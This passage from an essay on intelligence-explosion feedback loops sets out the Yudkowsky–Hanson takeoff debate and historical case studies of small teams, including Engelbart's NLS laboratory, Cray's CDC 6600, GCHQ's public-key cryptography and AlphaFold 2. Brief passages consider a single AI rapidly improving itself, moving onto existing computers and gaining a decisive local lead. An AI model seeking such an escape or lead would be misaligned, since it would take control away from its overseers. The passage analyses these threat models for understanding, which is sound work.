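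AI developers may be able to rely less on their supply chain by improving only their software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* concludes that a feedback loop in software alone would most likely start in the United States and would concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If the loop also depended on better chip technology, it would probably involve countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A loop across all of industry would spread power more widely and might give China and the Gulf states a larger part. Cunningham and colleagues note that an AI company with better models also earns more, so it can buy more chips and data without making them itself.

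### One slow step

The formula for *V* assumes that a team can make up for slow outside progress with faster progress of its own. Often it cannot, because it needs both. If every advance requires the team's work and the outside work in turn, the team's speed becomes

V = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/m).

However large *m* grows, this speed never exceeds 1/(1 − *s*). A team that does 10% of the work can go at most 11% faster, one that does half can go at most twice as fast, and one that does 90% can go at most ten times as fast. Real projects lie between the two formulas, because an engineer can sometimes replace a missing chip with better software and sometimes has to wait for the chip.

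Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with meals of one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second takes two, and so on, so nine meals take 54 units. If a factory could make the buns without any work, 54 units would still not be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar case in AI. If a program requires two processes that take an hour each, and AI makes one a hundred times faster, the program still takes just over an hour.

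Scientific instruments could slow a team down in the same way. Yudkowsky thought that astronomers who could think twice as fast would mostly become twice as frustrated about telescope time. But most laboratories shut down overnight so their researchers can sleep, which suggests that human thought is the slower step there. A sensible AI would put its effort into whatever was holding it back, but better instruments take much longer to build than better software.

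Fermi's reactor also depended on a slow step. About 0.6% of its neutrons came late, from fragments of atoms that had already split. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. So the reaction could grow only at their pace, and took two minutes to double. If all the neutrons had come immediately and *k* had been the same, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI project that needs new chip factories to keep its loop going cannot grow faster than people can build them. Burtsev derives a similar limit from the delay between finding an improvement and using it in the next system. If his ratio R is 1.2 and the delay is half a year, the effect of an early improvement takes at least about 1.9 years to double, however quickly the laboratory works in between.

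### Returns on reinvested intelligence

All of this leaves open how large *k* is. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked how much an AI would gain from using its intelligence to improve itself, and described three possibilities.

In the first, which he called a "fizzle", every further improvement takes exponentially more thinking. Suppose improvement is the base-10 logarithm of thinking, so a million units of thinking produce six units of improvement. If the AI adds those six units to its thinking, the total improvement is still almost exactly six. In the second, *k* is slightly above 1 for the world as a whole, and growth gradually speeds up, with each AI contributing at most a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the third, *k* is far above 1, and an AI can quickly rewrite its own software or move onto existing computers.

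He argued for the third possibility from human evolution. As far as he could tell, evolution did not need much more time to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than it had needed for the previous step, nor did it need an exponentially larger brain. He would have expected progress to slow down if intelligence became much harder to improve at each stage. One objection is that the gains came mainly from language, which a species can acquire only once. He accepted that humans might have crossed such thresholds but suspected that others lay ahead. The evidence is also indirect, because a step that was easy for evolution may be hard for engineers, and vice versa.

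In the economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth depends on how many times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth speeds up if that number is above one and slows if it is below one. The paper compares efficiency gains to population growth, since they let developers run more automated researchers on the same chips. Without them, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, which in this model cannot sustain exponential growth even if each researcher becomes more capable. Growth also slows if people still have to do some essential part of the work.

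Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of how close AI's feedback loop is to sustaining itself. They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. A company that relied on others for half of its progress would get only about half of that benefit, unless the others had equally good tools.

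Yudkowsky expected returns so large that most of these details wouldn't matter. If an AI could reach superintelligence five seconds after finding some simple trick, he wrote, its nearest rival would be very unlikely to find the same trick in that time. In the earlier formula, even a team with a 1% share could sustain its own loop if *k* were above 100. He called the five-second case too extreme to be plausible, but he still leaned towards a local takeoff. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and he said this had moved him towards thinking that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

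## Douglas Engelbart's laboratory as a test case

A team that tried to improve its own tools can give some idea of how large *k* is in practice. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over one such team, Douglas Engelbart's. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson called Engelbart the person he knew who had come closest to carrying out UberTool's plan. From 1963 to 1977, Engelbart led a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, that built computer tools and used them to build better ones.

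### The plan of 1962

In *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, Engelbart (1986) traced the idea to 1951, when he was a young electrical engineer looking for a worthwhile career. He had concluded that the difficulty of humanity's problems was growing faster than people's ability to solve them. Remembering the radar screens he had serviced, he pictured himself at a large computer display, working on text and diagrams with people at other displays.

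Engelbart joined SRI in 1957, and in October 1962 he set out his plan in a report for the US Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. In a shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he explained that he wanted to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems.

Engelbart thought this ability depended on a "tool system" of hardware and software and a "human system" of language, skills, methods and organisation, which had to develop together. A new tool would make some old methods worth changing, and the new methods would then require different tools. He expected very large gains, but only after a few generations of such changes.

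Engelbart could not improve everything at once, so he looked for innovations that would also help his group make further innovations. He called this bootstrapping, and it led him to concentrate on documents, because they hold the plans and arguments people need to decide what to improve next.

Curtis Carlson of SRI later described the idea in terms of compound interest. In his talk *What is the value proposition?*, each product becomes the tool for making the next, and each is better than the last by the same factor. If the factor is 1.2, ten rounds make the tools about 6.2 times as good. But the factor may change, and if it falls with each round, the gains level off, as they did for Yudkowsky's compiler.

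### The laboratory and its tools

Engelbart had trouble finding money at first. One agency turned him down because it doubted he could hire good enough programmers in Palo Alto, so far from the centres of computing. Early in 1963 he got support from J. C. R. Licklider, who had just taken over the computing office of the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Licklider asked him to work through a shared computer in Santa Monica, and the first year produced little. Engelbart credited Robert Taylor, then at NASA, with saving the project by offering more money. The Air Force's Rome Air Development Center also became a regular sponsor.

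Engelbart's team was small, though accounts of its size differ. He remembered a staff of about 18 in 1969 and about 45 in 1976. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002), a history of the group's decline, gives a figure of about 30 by 1969.

*A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes the laboratory just as its main system was coming into use. One computer served twelve workstations, ten of them in the researchers' own offices. Each workstation had a screen, a keyboard, a mouse and a five-key handset for typing with one hand. The software was called NLS, for "oN-Line System", and co-author William English helped build it.

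The researchers were also the subjects of their experiment. Engelbart and English wrote that the group had the "interesting (recursive) assignment" of developing tools that would make it better at that same assignment. The group wanted to do all its work on the computer, including specifications, designs, programs, memos, reading notes and much of its internal communication.

Changing a command in NLS shows how the loop was meant to work. The staff stored programs, like their other documents, as numbered outlines. A programmer could display only the top level of an outline, jump to a routine by giving its name, and keep several related passages on the screen while reading another. The programmer then edited a description, written in a special language, of what the user would do and how the computer would respond. A translator program turned this description into a working version of NLS.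 The staff had produced the translator in a similar way, by writing a description for another program, Tree Meta, so they could change the language too. Once the new version of NLS worked, they could use it to write the next change.

Some changes took more work. If a command needed an operation that NLS did not yet have, someone had to program that operation separately and sometimes alter the translator too.

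The group also used NLS for work other than programming, including meetings, management, handbook writing and teaching, according to *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop* (Engelbart, Watson and Norton, 1973). From about 1970 the staff filed memos and messages in a permanent, indexed store called the Journal, which collected more than 30,000 entries in five years. Bardini and Friedewald found the Journal a powerful tool for spreading information and discussing half-formed ideas, but were less sure that it ever helped with planning, which its designers had intended it to do.

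On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated NLS to about 1,000 computer professionals at a conference in San Francisco. He showed them the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing. People later called the event "the mother of all demos", and Charles Irby, who went on to work for Engelbart, remembered it as one of the most impressive things he had ever seen.

### How much faster the team became

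Engelbart's group never published a figure for how much its tools sped up its work. It did test individual devices, and found that people selected items on a screen faster and more accurately with a mouse than with a light pen or a joystick. Engelbart and English also reported that the staff could design and make some changes to NLS "very quickly", and that working on the computer greatly reduced the effort of programming. These reports were the builders' own impressions of particular tasks. To estimate *k*, we would need to know how long comparable improvements took with each version of NLS, and whether that time kept falling.

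The Doug Engelbart Institute, which continues his work, credits the bootstrapping strategy with "unprecedented results". The laboratory was inventive, but a talented group with steady funding can invent a great deal without getting faster. Donald Wallace, who worked there, thought the laboratory had assembled the best people in the industry at the time, almost by accident.

The order of events provides some indirect evidence of how strong the loop was. The main system came into use in 1968, after five years of development on three earlier computers. If the loop was strong, the group should have improved its tools faster and faster from then on. In 1969 the staff designed a way to divide the screen into windows and built the Journal and a mail system, and over the next two years they moved NLS to a more capable computer. But by 1972 the group was contributing much less to its largest outside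 project. Several of its best programmers had left by then, so the slowdown does not prove that the loop was weak, but nothing in the record suggests that the work was accelerating.

The new computer also shows how much the group relied on others. In 1963 it had used a machine that cost more than $100,000 and had memory for only about 8,000 short numbers. The much better machines that followed came mostly from manufacturers, and NLS did nothing to speed up their work. Even a large gain inside the laboratory would have had little effect on its progress from better computers, as in Yudkowsky's example of a company that makes 1% of the progress it uses.

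### Decline and spread

In April 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run an information centre for the ARPANET, the computer network that ARPA was planning and which later grew into the internet. He hoped that people on the network would use NLS and help improve it. His staff were unhappy about the commitment. Most of the other laboratories wanted something closer to a library, and some saw little need for a centre at all. The centre went online in late 1971. Within weeks Richard Watson, one of Engelbart's senior staff, wrote that people working on the network regarded the centre and the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke".

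English, Jeff Rulifson and other experienced members had already left in 1970 and 1971 for the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which the copier company Xerox had just founded nearby. In January 1972 Engelbart divided the remaining staff into four discussion groups to try to improve relations among them. Each group had to meet for at least two hours a week. Some members liked the groups and others wanted to end them. A consultant reported in September that the laboratory had an unacknowledged clash of values and that Engelbart's relationships with his staff dominated its work.

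Some of the staff also joined Erhard Seminars Training, a commercial self-improvement course, and Engelbart offered to pay half the cost. Bardini and Friedewald thought the course deepened the divisions, and wrote that some people gave up research and moved to communes. They relied partly on a lightly fictionalised account by the computer scientist Jacques Vallée. Vallée stood by it in an interview, but its details are less certain than those in the laboratory's own memos.

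Bardini and Friedewald wrote that ARPA stopped its funding in 1974. Engelbart remembered significant support from ARPA and the Air Force until 1977, but said that from 1974 the money increasingly went to work for other organisations and his own programme "virtually stopped". In 1977 SRI sold the system to Tymshare, a computer services company, which renamed it Augment and marketed it to offices. McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft manufacturer, bought Tymshare in 1984, and Augment faded away.

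By then other companies were selling the ideas in a different form. PARC's designers kept the mouse but combined it with an ordinary keyboard and commands that a beginner could find on the screen. Engelbart thought that combination made no sense. Xerox put a mouse and windows in an office computer, the Star, in 1981. Apple followed with the Macintosh in 1984 and Microsoft with Windows in 1985. Hypertext, or text with links to other text, reached the public through the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee proposed in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The Mosaic browser made the web popular after its release in 1993, 25 years after Engelbart's demonstration.

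A reader of Yudkowsky's post on Overcoming Bias objected that Engelbart's idea had worked, because the wider world had built the tool and engineers could not design the next generation of computer chips without the current one. If he is right, the feedback loop was global.

### Why the laboratory did not pull ahead

Hanson's explanation was that the tools needed thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. The trouble at the information centre fits this well. In October 1973 Watson complained that NLS was not "finished through to the level of detail necessary" for much of the centre's work. Programmers in one laboratory had designed NLS for their own needs, and people elsewhere on the network wanted other things from it. The laboratory's mail system never caught on outside because simpler, less powerful programs were already available.

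However, this is a better explanation of why NLS did not spread than of why it did not make its own builders much faster. Rulifson recalled that the 1968 system had 512 single-keystroke commands, and that people who used it all day knew them all. They had spent years fitting the system to their work, so a missing menu would have mattered little to them. In a 1998 talk with Engelbart, printed as *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (1999), Rulifson complained that the pursuit of easy interfaces for a mass public had ruined innovation in the field. He was hardly neutral, having helped to build the alternative, but he had a point, since a large market may mostly pay for small improvements that do not help toolmakers.

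Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools helped with the visible parts of intellectual work, such as typing and rearranging text, but left the same human brains to do the thinking. If Engelbart expected a 20% improvement in writing but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work consisted of struggling with a typewriter, the real improvement would be 2%. Yudkowsky made up these numbers as an illustration, and admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper.

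The group's own description of NLS partly supports him. Engelbart and English thought that a service for answering questions would help people study their files, but they did not have one. NLS could find every statement that contained a certain word, but the reader had to work out the answer from them. It also could not settle the arguments of 1972 and 1973 over what the laboratory was for. But the tools did more than speed up typing. The translator saved programmers from writing some of their code by hand, and Engelbart had always planned to change people's working methods as well as their tools. Nobody measured whether those changes led to better ideas.

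Yudkowsky also suspected that Engelbart had designed for people as clever as himself, and that there were no others. In the 1998 talk, however, Engelbart called himself almost helpless in many practical matters and said that the laboratory had depended on people like Rulifson, English and Irby. He had received credit for an early "remote procedure call" system, which lets one computer run a program on another, but he had not known what the term meant when his staff told him about it.

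Other accounts emphasise money and management. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson wrote that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and that his team dispersed. The decline seems to have been slower, since by Engelbart's figures the staff kept growing until 1976. English and Rulifson left several years before the break in funding in 1974, so a shortage of money cannot explain their departures, or why the group failed to accelerate before the break, when sponsors were still paying for Engelbart's own programme.

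Management is a better explanation for the timing. The same people had to run a dependable service and keep changing the system it ran on, and in 1972 they complained that Engelbart made plans without them. The laboratory also fitted badly into SRI, where small groups of researchers usually formed around separate projects. Engelbart wrote that he had never fully understood the collapse, but that in his worst moments he blamed only himself. Poor management could have wasted the benefits of a strong feedback loop or made a weak one more disappointing, and the record does not show which.

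Engelbart later put more of the blame on how organisations invest. *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2003) divides an organisation's work into three kinds. In a lawnmower factory, A work is making mowers, B work is improving the factory, and C work is improving the way people improve factories. If the factory makes 100 mowers a day and B work raises its output by 5% a year, it will make about 163 a day after ten years. If C work doubles that rate to 10%, it will make about 259. Engelbart thought companies neglected C work even though small investments in it could bring very large returns.

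Engelbart (2002), in an earlier version of *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, argued that markets are bad at valuing things that nobody yet buys or sells. When Mosaic appeared, companies were selling programs for reading electronic documents for as much as $50 per user. Mosaic did less, but it was free and could open pages anywhere on the web. According to Engelbart, the market at first placed no value on it, and even Microsoft began by building its own closed network.

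His own career does not fit this explanation well. From 1963 to 1974 government agencies paid him to do almost exactly what he called C work, so a lack of market investment cannot be why his laboratory failed to take off in those years. Private companies did not ignore the field either, and Xerox hired some of his best people. He had written in 1986 that the market was not at fault when someone tried to sell it something it was not ready for. His argument better explains what happened after 1974, when his sponsors wanted results for their own purposes and few organisations wanted tools that took so much learning.

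Engelbart wanted governments and groups of companies to pay for C work together, because even competitors could share the results, and he gave the internet as an example. Different teams would try different approaches and tell each other what they learned. In this respect his plan was closer to Hanson's global loop than to UberTool.

### An open laboratory

Engelbart and English hoped to pass on their system, whole or in parts, to people in many other fields, and the laboratory showed its best ideas to a hall full of potential competitors. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart had never suggested his team might take over the world. The case is therefore evidence about whether a loop of tools improving tools was strong enough to speed up one group, but it is much weaker evidence about what a secretive company could have done.

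Even as a test of the loop's strength, the case is limited. There was no similar laboratory with better management or without NLS to compare it with, and all four explanations could be partly true. The group also lost some of its most experienced members only two or three years after the main system came into use. The simplest reading is that *k* was well below 1, but a stronger loop in a badly run laboratory might have left much the same record. Yudkowsky thought the result would have been different if the tool had been a mind that could take over the work of engineers outside the laboratory, which no tool of the 1960s could do.

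The moves to Xerox are relevant to secrecy because they show how quickly a group's knowledge can leave with its people. To keep a lead, a company in Engelbart's position would have needed to keep its programmers as well as its software.

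## Small computing teams that beat larger rivals

The best historical evidence that a company like UberTool could succeed comes from small teams that got well ahead of larger organisations. They include Seymour Cray's computer designers at Control Data in the 1960s, a few mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ in the 1970s, and the AlphaFold group at DeepMind in 2020. Engelbart's laboratory, by contrast, never set out to beat a competitor.

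### Seymour Cray and the Control Data 6600

In August 1963 Control Data, a six-year-old company in Minnesota, announced a computer called the 6600. Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, wrote to his senior managers on 28 August that he understood Control Data's laboratory had "only 34 people including the janitor", of whom 14 were engineers and 4 were programmers. He asked why IBM, with its "vast development activities", had lost the lead to them. The Computer History Museum's *Watson Jr. memo about CDC 6600* credits IBM's archive for its copy, and *Tom Watson and Seymour Cray quotes*, a message to a historians' mailing list, traces the wording to Watson's memoirs. Cray is famously said to have replied that Watson seemed to have answered his own question, but the message's writer could not authenticate this.

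Watson was repeating what he had heard, and other counts differ. In *Recollections*, the IBM physicist Kolsky (1999) remembered people saying that "16 men and a janitor" were building the machine. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *Reminiscences of computer architecture and computer design at Control Data Corporation* (1975), one of the company's engineers said there were about three actual designers: Cray, Jim Thornton and Les Davis. IBM had more than 100,000 employees, though most had nothing to do with supercomputers.

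The 6600 carried out about three million instructions a second and was roughly three times as fast as IBM's Stretch, the previous record holder. Its main processor could work on several instructions at once, while ten small processors handled input and output. According to the Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600's Five Year Reign*, no computer surpassed it until 1969, when Control Data released the 7600, also designed by Cray. The company sold about 100 of the 6600, though Dolan Toth, one of its engineers, recalled that Cray had expected a market for about six.

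Toth thought that small groups designed computers faster. About six designers took longer on another Control Data machine, the 3200, than three or four took on the more powerful 3600. He believed that half as many people would have finished the 3200 sooner, because they would have had fewer connections between their parts to agree on. His colleagues also blamed instructions that kept changing and the lack of one person who understood the whole machine, as Cray understood the 6600. So good leadership may explain a team's speed as much as its small size does.

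Cray's group also relied heavily on other people's work. It began designing the 6600 in autumn 1960 and stopped the following summer because its circuits were too slow. The group started again after Fairchild, a semiconductor company, supplied a faster transistor. Other Control Data engineers slowed down the rejected circuit and used it in the 3600, so the salesmen had something to sell in the meantime. Kolsky wrote that the National Security Agency and the nuclear weapons laboratories set the pace for computer development in those years, and the weapons laboratories were among the first to buy the 6600. The group's in-house share, as defined earlier, was much smaller than the story of 34 people against IBM suggests.

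Cray's team also won partly because IBM, its largest rival, had largely stopped competing just as the team was restarting its design. IBM delivered the first Stretch in April 1961, about a year late and slower than promised, and then cut the price so far that IBM was sure to lose money. Watson criticised the Stretch engineers in a speech, and later called his treatment of them "a grievous mistake". By Kolsky's account, the speech shut down supercomputer development at IBM for at least three years. A single project survived, as a proposed extension of IBM's next family of computers.

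Control Data's clear technical lead did not protect its sales when IBM returned with advantages that a small company lacked. IBM announced faster models long before it could deliver them, and many customers waited instead of buying a 6600. Control Data sued in December 1968, and IBM settled in 1973 with cash and a computer services business, together worth more than $600 million according to the Computer History Museum. The museum writes that IBM never shipped its "6600 killer", but Communications of the ACM's *IBM's Single-Processor Supercomputer Efforts* records that IBM built 17 machines of the resulting Models 91 and 95.

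### The end of Cray-style supercomputers

Cray left Control Data in 1972 and founded Cray Research. Its first computer, the Cray-1 of 1976, was a vector machine, which can apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. According to *Linux and High-Performance Computing* (2026), vector machines dominated supercomputing from then on. In 1990 Eugene Brooks, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, predicted in a talk called "Attack of the Killer Micros" that vector machines would fall behind microprocessors, the single-chip processors that companies were mass-producing for ordinary computers.

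Brooks was right, mainly because desktop processors had a much larger market than supercomputers. Suppose a new processor costs $100 million to design. A company that sells 100 supercomputers has to recover $1 million from each one, while a company that sells 10 million desktop processors has to recover only $10 from each. The second company can afford a new design every year or two. Its processors may be slower at first, but a supercomputer builder can buy thousands of them and connect them.

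The change took about a decade. The TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, began in 1993. One of its early reports, *Vector Computers versus MPP*, still counted 314 vector machines among the 500 systems. Their competitors included massively parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors. By 1997, companies such as Silicon Graphics and IBM were building supercomputers from the same circuit boards as their successful workstations (Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues, 1997, *Changing technologies of HPC*). Two years later, *The marketplace for high performance computers* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 1999) found that only companies with large sales in business databases and finance could still afford to develop hardware for scientific computing.

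According to *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (2022), clusters of relatively cheap standard computers made up most new systems on the TOP500 list by 2004. By 2022, 96% of the listed systems used x86-64 processors, the type found in most personal computers. Many supercomputers now also use graphics processors, first developed for video games. *China's LineShine Tops TOP500, Becomes World's Fastest Supercomputer* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, June 2026) reported that 81% of the systems used products from Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips.

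Cray and the companies that followed his approach therefore led for roughly 25 years, far longer than the other two leads considered here. They lost that lead mostly to chip makers who were serving other customers and whose progress came from a whole industry. Silicon Graphics bought Cray Research in 1996.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Delivering keys safely is expensive, and *Non-secret encryption* describes it as a major problem for the British military in the late 1960s. In 1969 James Ellis of GCHQ saw that sharing a key beforehand might be unnecessary. If a receiver could publish instructions for encoding messages while keeping the decoding information secret, anyone could send the receiver coded messages.

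Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* traces Ellis's idea to a classified American scheme in which the receiver of a telephone call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so an eavesdropper hears only noise. Ellis showed in a secret report of January 1970 that a written version was possible in principle, but he had no practical way to do it.

Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, found one almost four years later. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), dated 20 November, describes a method in which the receiver chooses two prime numbers, multiplies them and sends out only the product. Suppose the primes are 5 and 7, so the product is 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the power of 35, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18. The receiver uses the two primes to calculate the power needed for decoding,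 which is 11. Raising 18 to the power of 11 and dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original number. Anyone can split 35 into its factors, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to do the same with a product hundreds of digits long.

In 1974 a third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found another method. The teams that unknowingly competed with these three men were also very small. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the general idea and a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found essentially the method that Cocks had described. GCHQ's lead was about seven years for the idea, between three and four years for Cocks's method and two years for Williamson's.

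The MIT researchers patented their method and in 1982 founded a company to sell it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes the ideas Diffie introduced as the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet. GCHQ did not announce its own discoveries until 1997. It released Ellis's two 1970 papers much later, as The Aperiodical reported in *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. Schneier writes that experts accept GCHQ's claim to have been first.

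Secrecy stopped others from copying GCHQ, but not from having the same idea. Computers were becoming cheaper and more connected, so people outside intelligence agencies also had reasons to want private messages without shared keys, and they could use the same published mathematics. A secret lead lasts only until someone else finds the same idea, and the team that holds it may be unable to tell whether anyone is looking.

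Secrecy may also have made the discovery less useful to its owner. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, a popular account, offers only a report that GCHQ hesitated to use the method because it was unsure the code was safe. That would have been a reasonable worry, since people come to trust a code mainly when many skilled attackers have failed to break it. The MIT group invited attacks by offering $100 to anyone who could decode a message protected by a 129-digit number. Nobody succeeded until 1994, and the solution took hundreds of volunteers' computers.

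GCHQ is an imperfect model for a secretive company. It had no plan to sell anything, and there is no sign in the record that it assigned many people to improve the discovery. A company with the same head start might have spent those years building products. It would then have had to either keep the method secret from its customers or patent it, which requires publishing it.

### AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested how well researchers can predict the shape from the order. The organisers collect shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and give the competitors only the order of the amino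 acids.

CASP scores each prediction from 0 to 100 by how many amino acids are close to their measured positions, and its organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement. Until 2016 the best median score on the hardest proteins was around 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018 with just under 60. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 on all of them.

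The margin over the roughly one hundred other groups was just as unusual. CASP scores each group on each protein by how many standard deviations it is above the average, then ranks the groups by their totals. AlphaFold 2 scored 244, and the second-placed group, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, scored 91. AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

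DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold lists 34 authors. The team was small compared with the whole field but larger than most rival groups. It also had more money. Training took a few weeks on hardware that DeepMind compared to 100 to 200 graphics processors, which was modest for Google but more than most university laboratories could spare.

The team could not have done it without public data. It trained the system on about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that biologists had been filling since 1971. It also used large public databases of amino-acid sequences. When two positions in a protein tend to change together from one species to another, they are often close together in the folded shape. Academic groups had been using this clue for years. DeepMind contributed a neural network that learned to use such clues much better and turn them directly into a three-dimensional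 shape.

DeepMind described its method briefly at the contest's closing meeting in December 2020. Baker's group used that outline and its own ideas to build a system called RoseTTAFold, and released a description in June 2021. The system's accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's, although DeepMind had not yet published the details or the code. On 15 July both groups published their papers, and DeepMind released its code. By the end of 2022 a group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University had built and trained its own version of AlphaFold 2, called OpenFold, with similar accuracy.

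DeepMind had an enormous lead over Baker's second-place group in 2020, but Baker's group came close in little more than six months. A short talk by DeepMind seems to have been enough to show them what was possible and roughly how. AlphaFold 2 is therefore weak evidence about how long a lead would last if the leader kept its methods secret.

Predicting the shape of a single protein is now routine. DeepMind did not enter the 2022 contest, and most of the leading groups built their entries on AlphaFold 2. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind. Research has moved on to how proteins bind to drugs, to DNA and to one another. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts these interactions, in May 2024 and at first withheld the code, but by the end of that year groups at MIT and elsewhere had released programs with similar accuracy. In February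 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company spun out of DeepMind, reported a system that it said was much more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on difficult cases, but did not publish its method. How long others take to match it will be better evidence about the effect of secrecy than AlphaFold 2 is.

### Whether any lead fed on itself

| | Control Data 6600 | GCHQ | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | About 34 people, 3 of them main designers | 3 known inventors | 34 authors |
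| Rivals | IBM, with over 100,000 employees but little active work on supercomputers | Two small university groups | About 100 research groups, mostly smaller |
| Taken from outside | Fairchild's transistors, government orders | A wartime idea, published mathematics | Public structures and sequences, earlier academic methods |
| Length of lead | 5 years for the machine, about 25 for the approach | 2 to 7 years | Just over 6 months until a rival came close |
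| What ended it | Mass-market microprocessors | Independent discovery | A public talk, then published code |

UberTool's plan requires a lead that helps the company get further ahead, and Control Data had this to some extent. In reminiscences recorded by the Charles Babbage Institute, the engineer Chuck Hawley described Big Character, a small test machine the company built while developing its first large computer, the 1604. The engineers used it to automate some of the 1604's design work. Cray then seems to have tidied up Big Character's design and turned it into the 160, a small computer that sold well. Control Data used 160s to handle input and output for 1604s, and this experience probably led Cray to put ten small processors in the 6600.

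If this loop had been strong, Cray's group should have produced new machines faster and faster. Control Data delivered the first 1604 around January 1960, the first 6600 in September 1964 and the 7600 in 1969, each about five years after the last. Cray began work on the 8600 in 1968, but the design had problems with heat and reliability, and Control Data cancelled it in 1974, after he had left. The Cray-1 came out seven years after the 7600. Each machine was much more ambitious than the last, so better tools may have helped the group keep up as the work became harder, but they did not shorten the time between machines.

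Cray's earlier successes did help fund his later work. Sales of the 1604 helped pay for the 6600, which made him famous enough to raise money for his own company. Hanson lists this advantage of earlier wins, and it does not require a team's research to get any faster.

At GCHQ, each discovery led to the next. Cocks solved the problem Ellis had set, and Williamson's paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, cites both. But a new code does not help mathematicians find more codes, and the known discoveries ended after about five years.

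DeepMind used a feedback loop to train AlphaFold 2. After training a first version on measured structures, the team used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins. They kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores and trained a new version on both the measurements and the predictions, which made it more accurate. DeepMind used this procedure for the final system but did not report a series of rounds with growing gains, and the predictions could add only a limited amount of information to the measurements. AlphaFold 2 also could not design a better neural network. Once its code was public, it sped up DeepMind's competitors as much as DeepMind.

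So none of the three records shows a local loop with *k* above 1. This is weaker evidence against UberTool than it may seem, because none of these teams was mainly trying to build tools that would speed up its own research. Engelbart's laboratory was trying to do that, and its loop did not take off either. The three teams do show that a few people can do something that much larger organisations cannot, and Cray's team shows that they can stay ahead for years.

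### The small teams that left no record

These cases are famous because the small team won. If 1,000 small teams challenge larger rivals and each has a 1% chance of success, about ten will win. About ten would also win if there were only 20 teams and each had an even chance. Telling these situations apart requires counting the failures, and small companies that fail early seldom leave records.

Some failures are on record because well-known people or companies took part. In 1965 Watson, impressed by what Cray had done with a small, isolated group, moved one of IBM's supercomputer projects to California under the name Advanced Computer Systems. According to Communications of the ACM, its staff included two future winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The team designed a processor that could start up to seven instructions at once, and one member, Lynn Conway, invented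 a way to run instructions out of order. Computer makers did not combine her method with such a design for another twenty years. IBM changed the plan in 1968 to make the machine compatible with its other computers, and cancelled the project the next year. IBM later funded Supercomputer Systems, a company that went bankrupt in 1993 before delivering a computer.

Cray's own career is a fairer test, because the designer stays the same. He always preferred to work with small groups far from headquarters. He built the 6600, the 7600 and the Cray-1 this way, but he used the same approach on the 8600, which never worked, and at Cray Computer Corporation, which went bankrupt in 1995. Even the 6600 could have failed. Toth recalled that when managers asked Cray how much of his equipment to count as inventory and how much as scrap, he put the project's chances at about fifty-fifty and told them to call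 half of it scrap.

The choice of rivals can mislead too. IBM looks clumsy in 1963 because that was the year it was hurt by having abandoned supercomputers. In the same decade, its large teams produced the System/360, the family of machines that dominated business computing. Anyone who compares the best small teams with large companies at their worst will conclude that small teams usually win.

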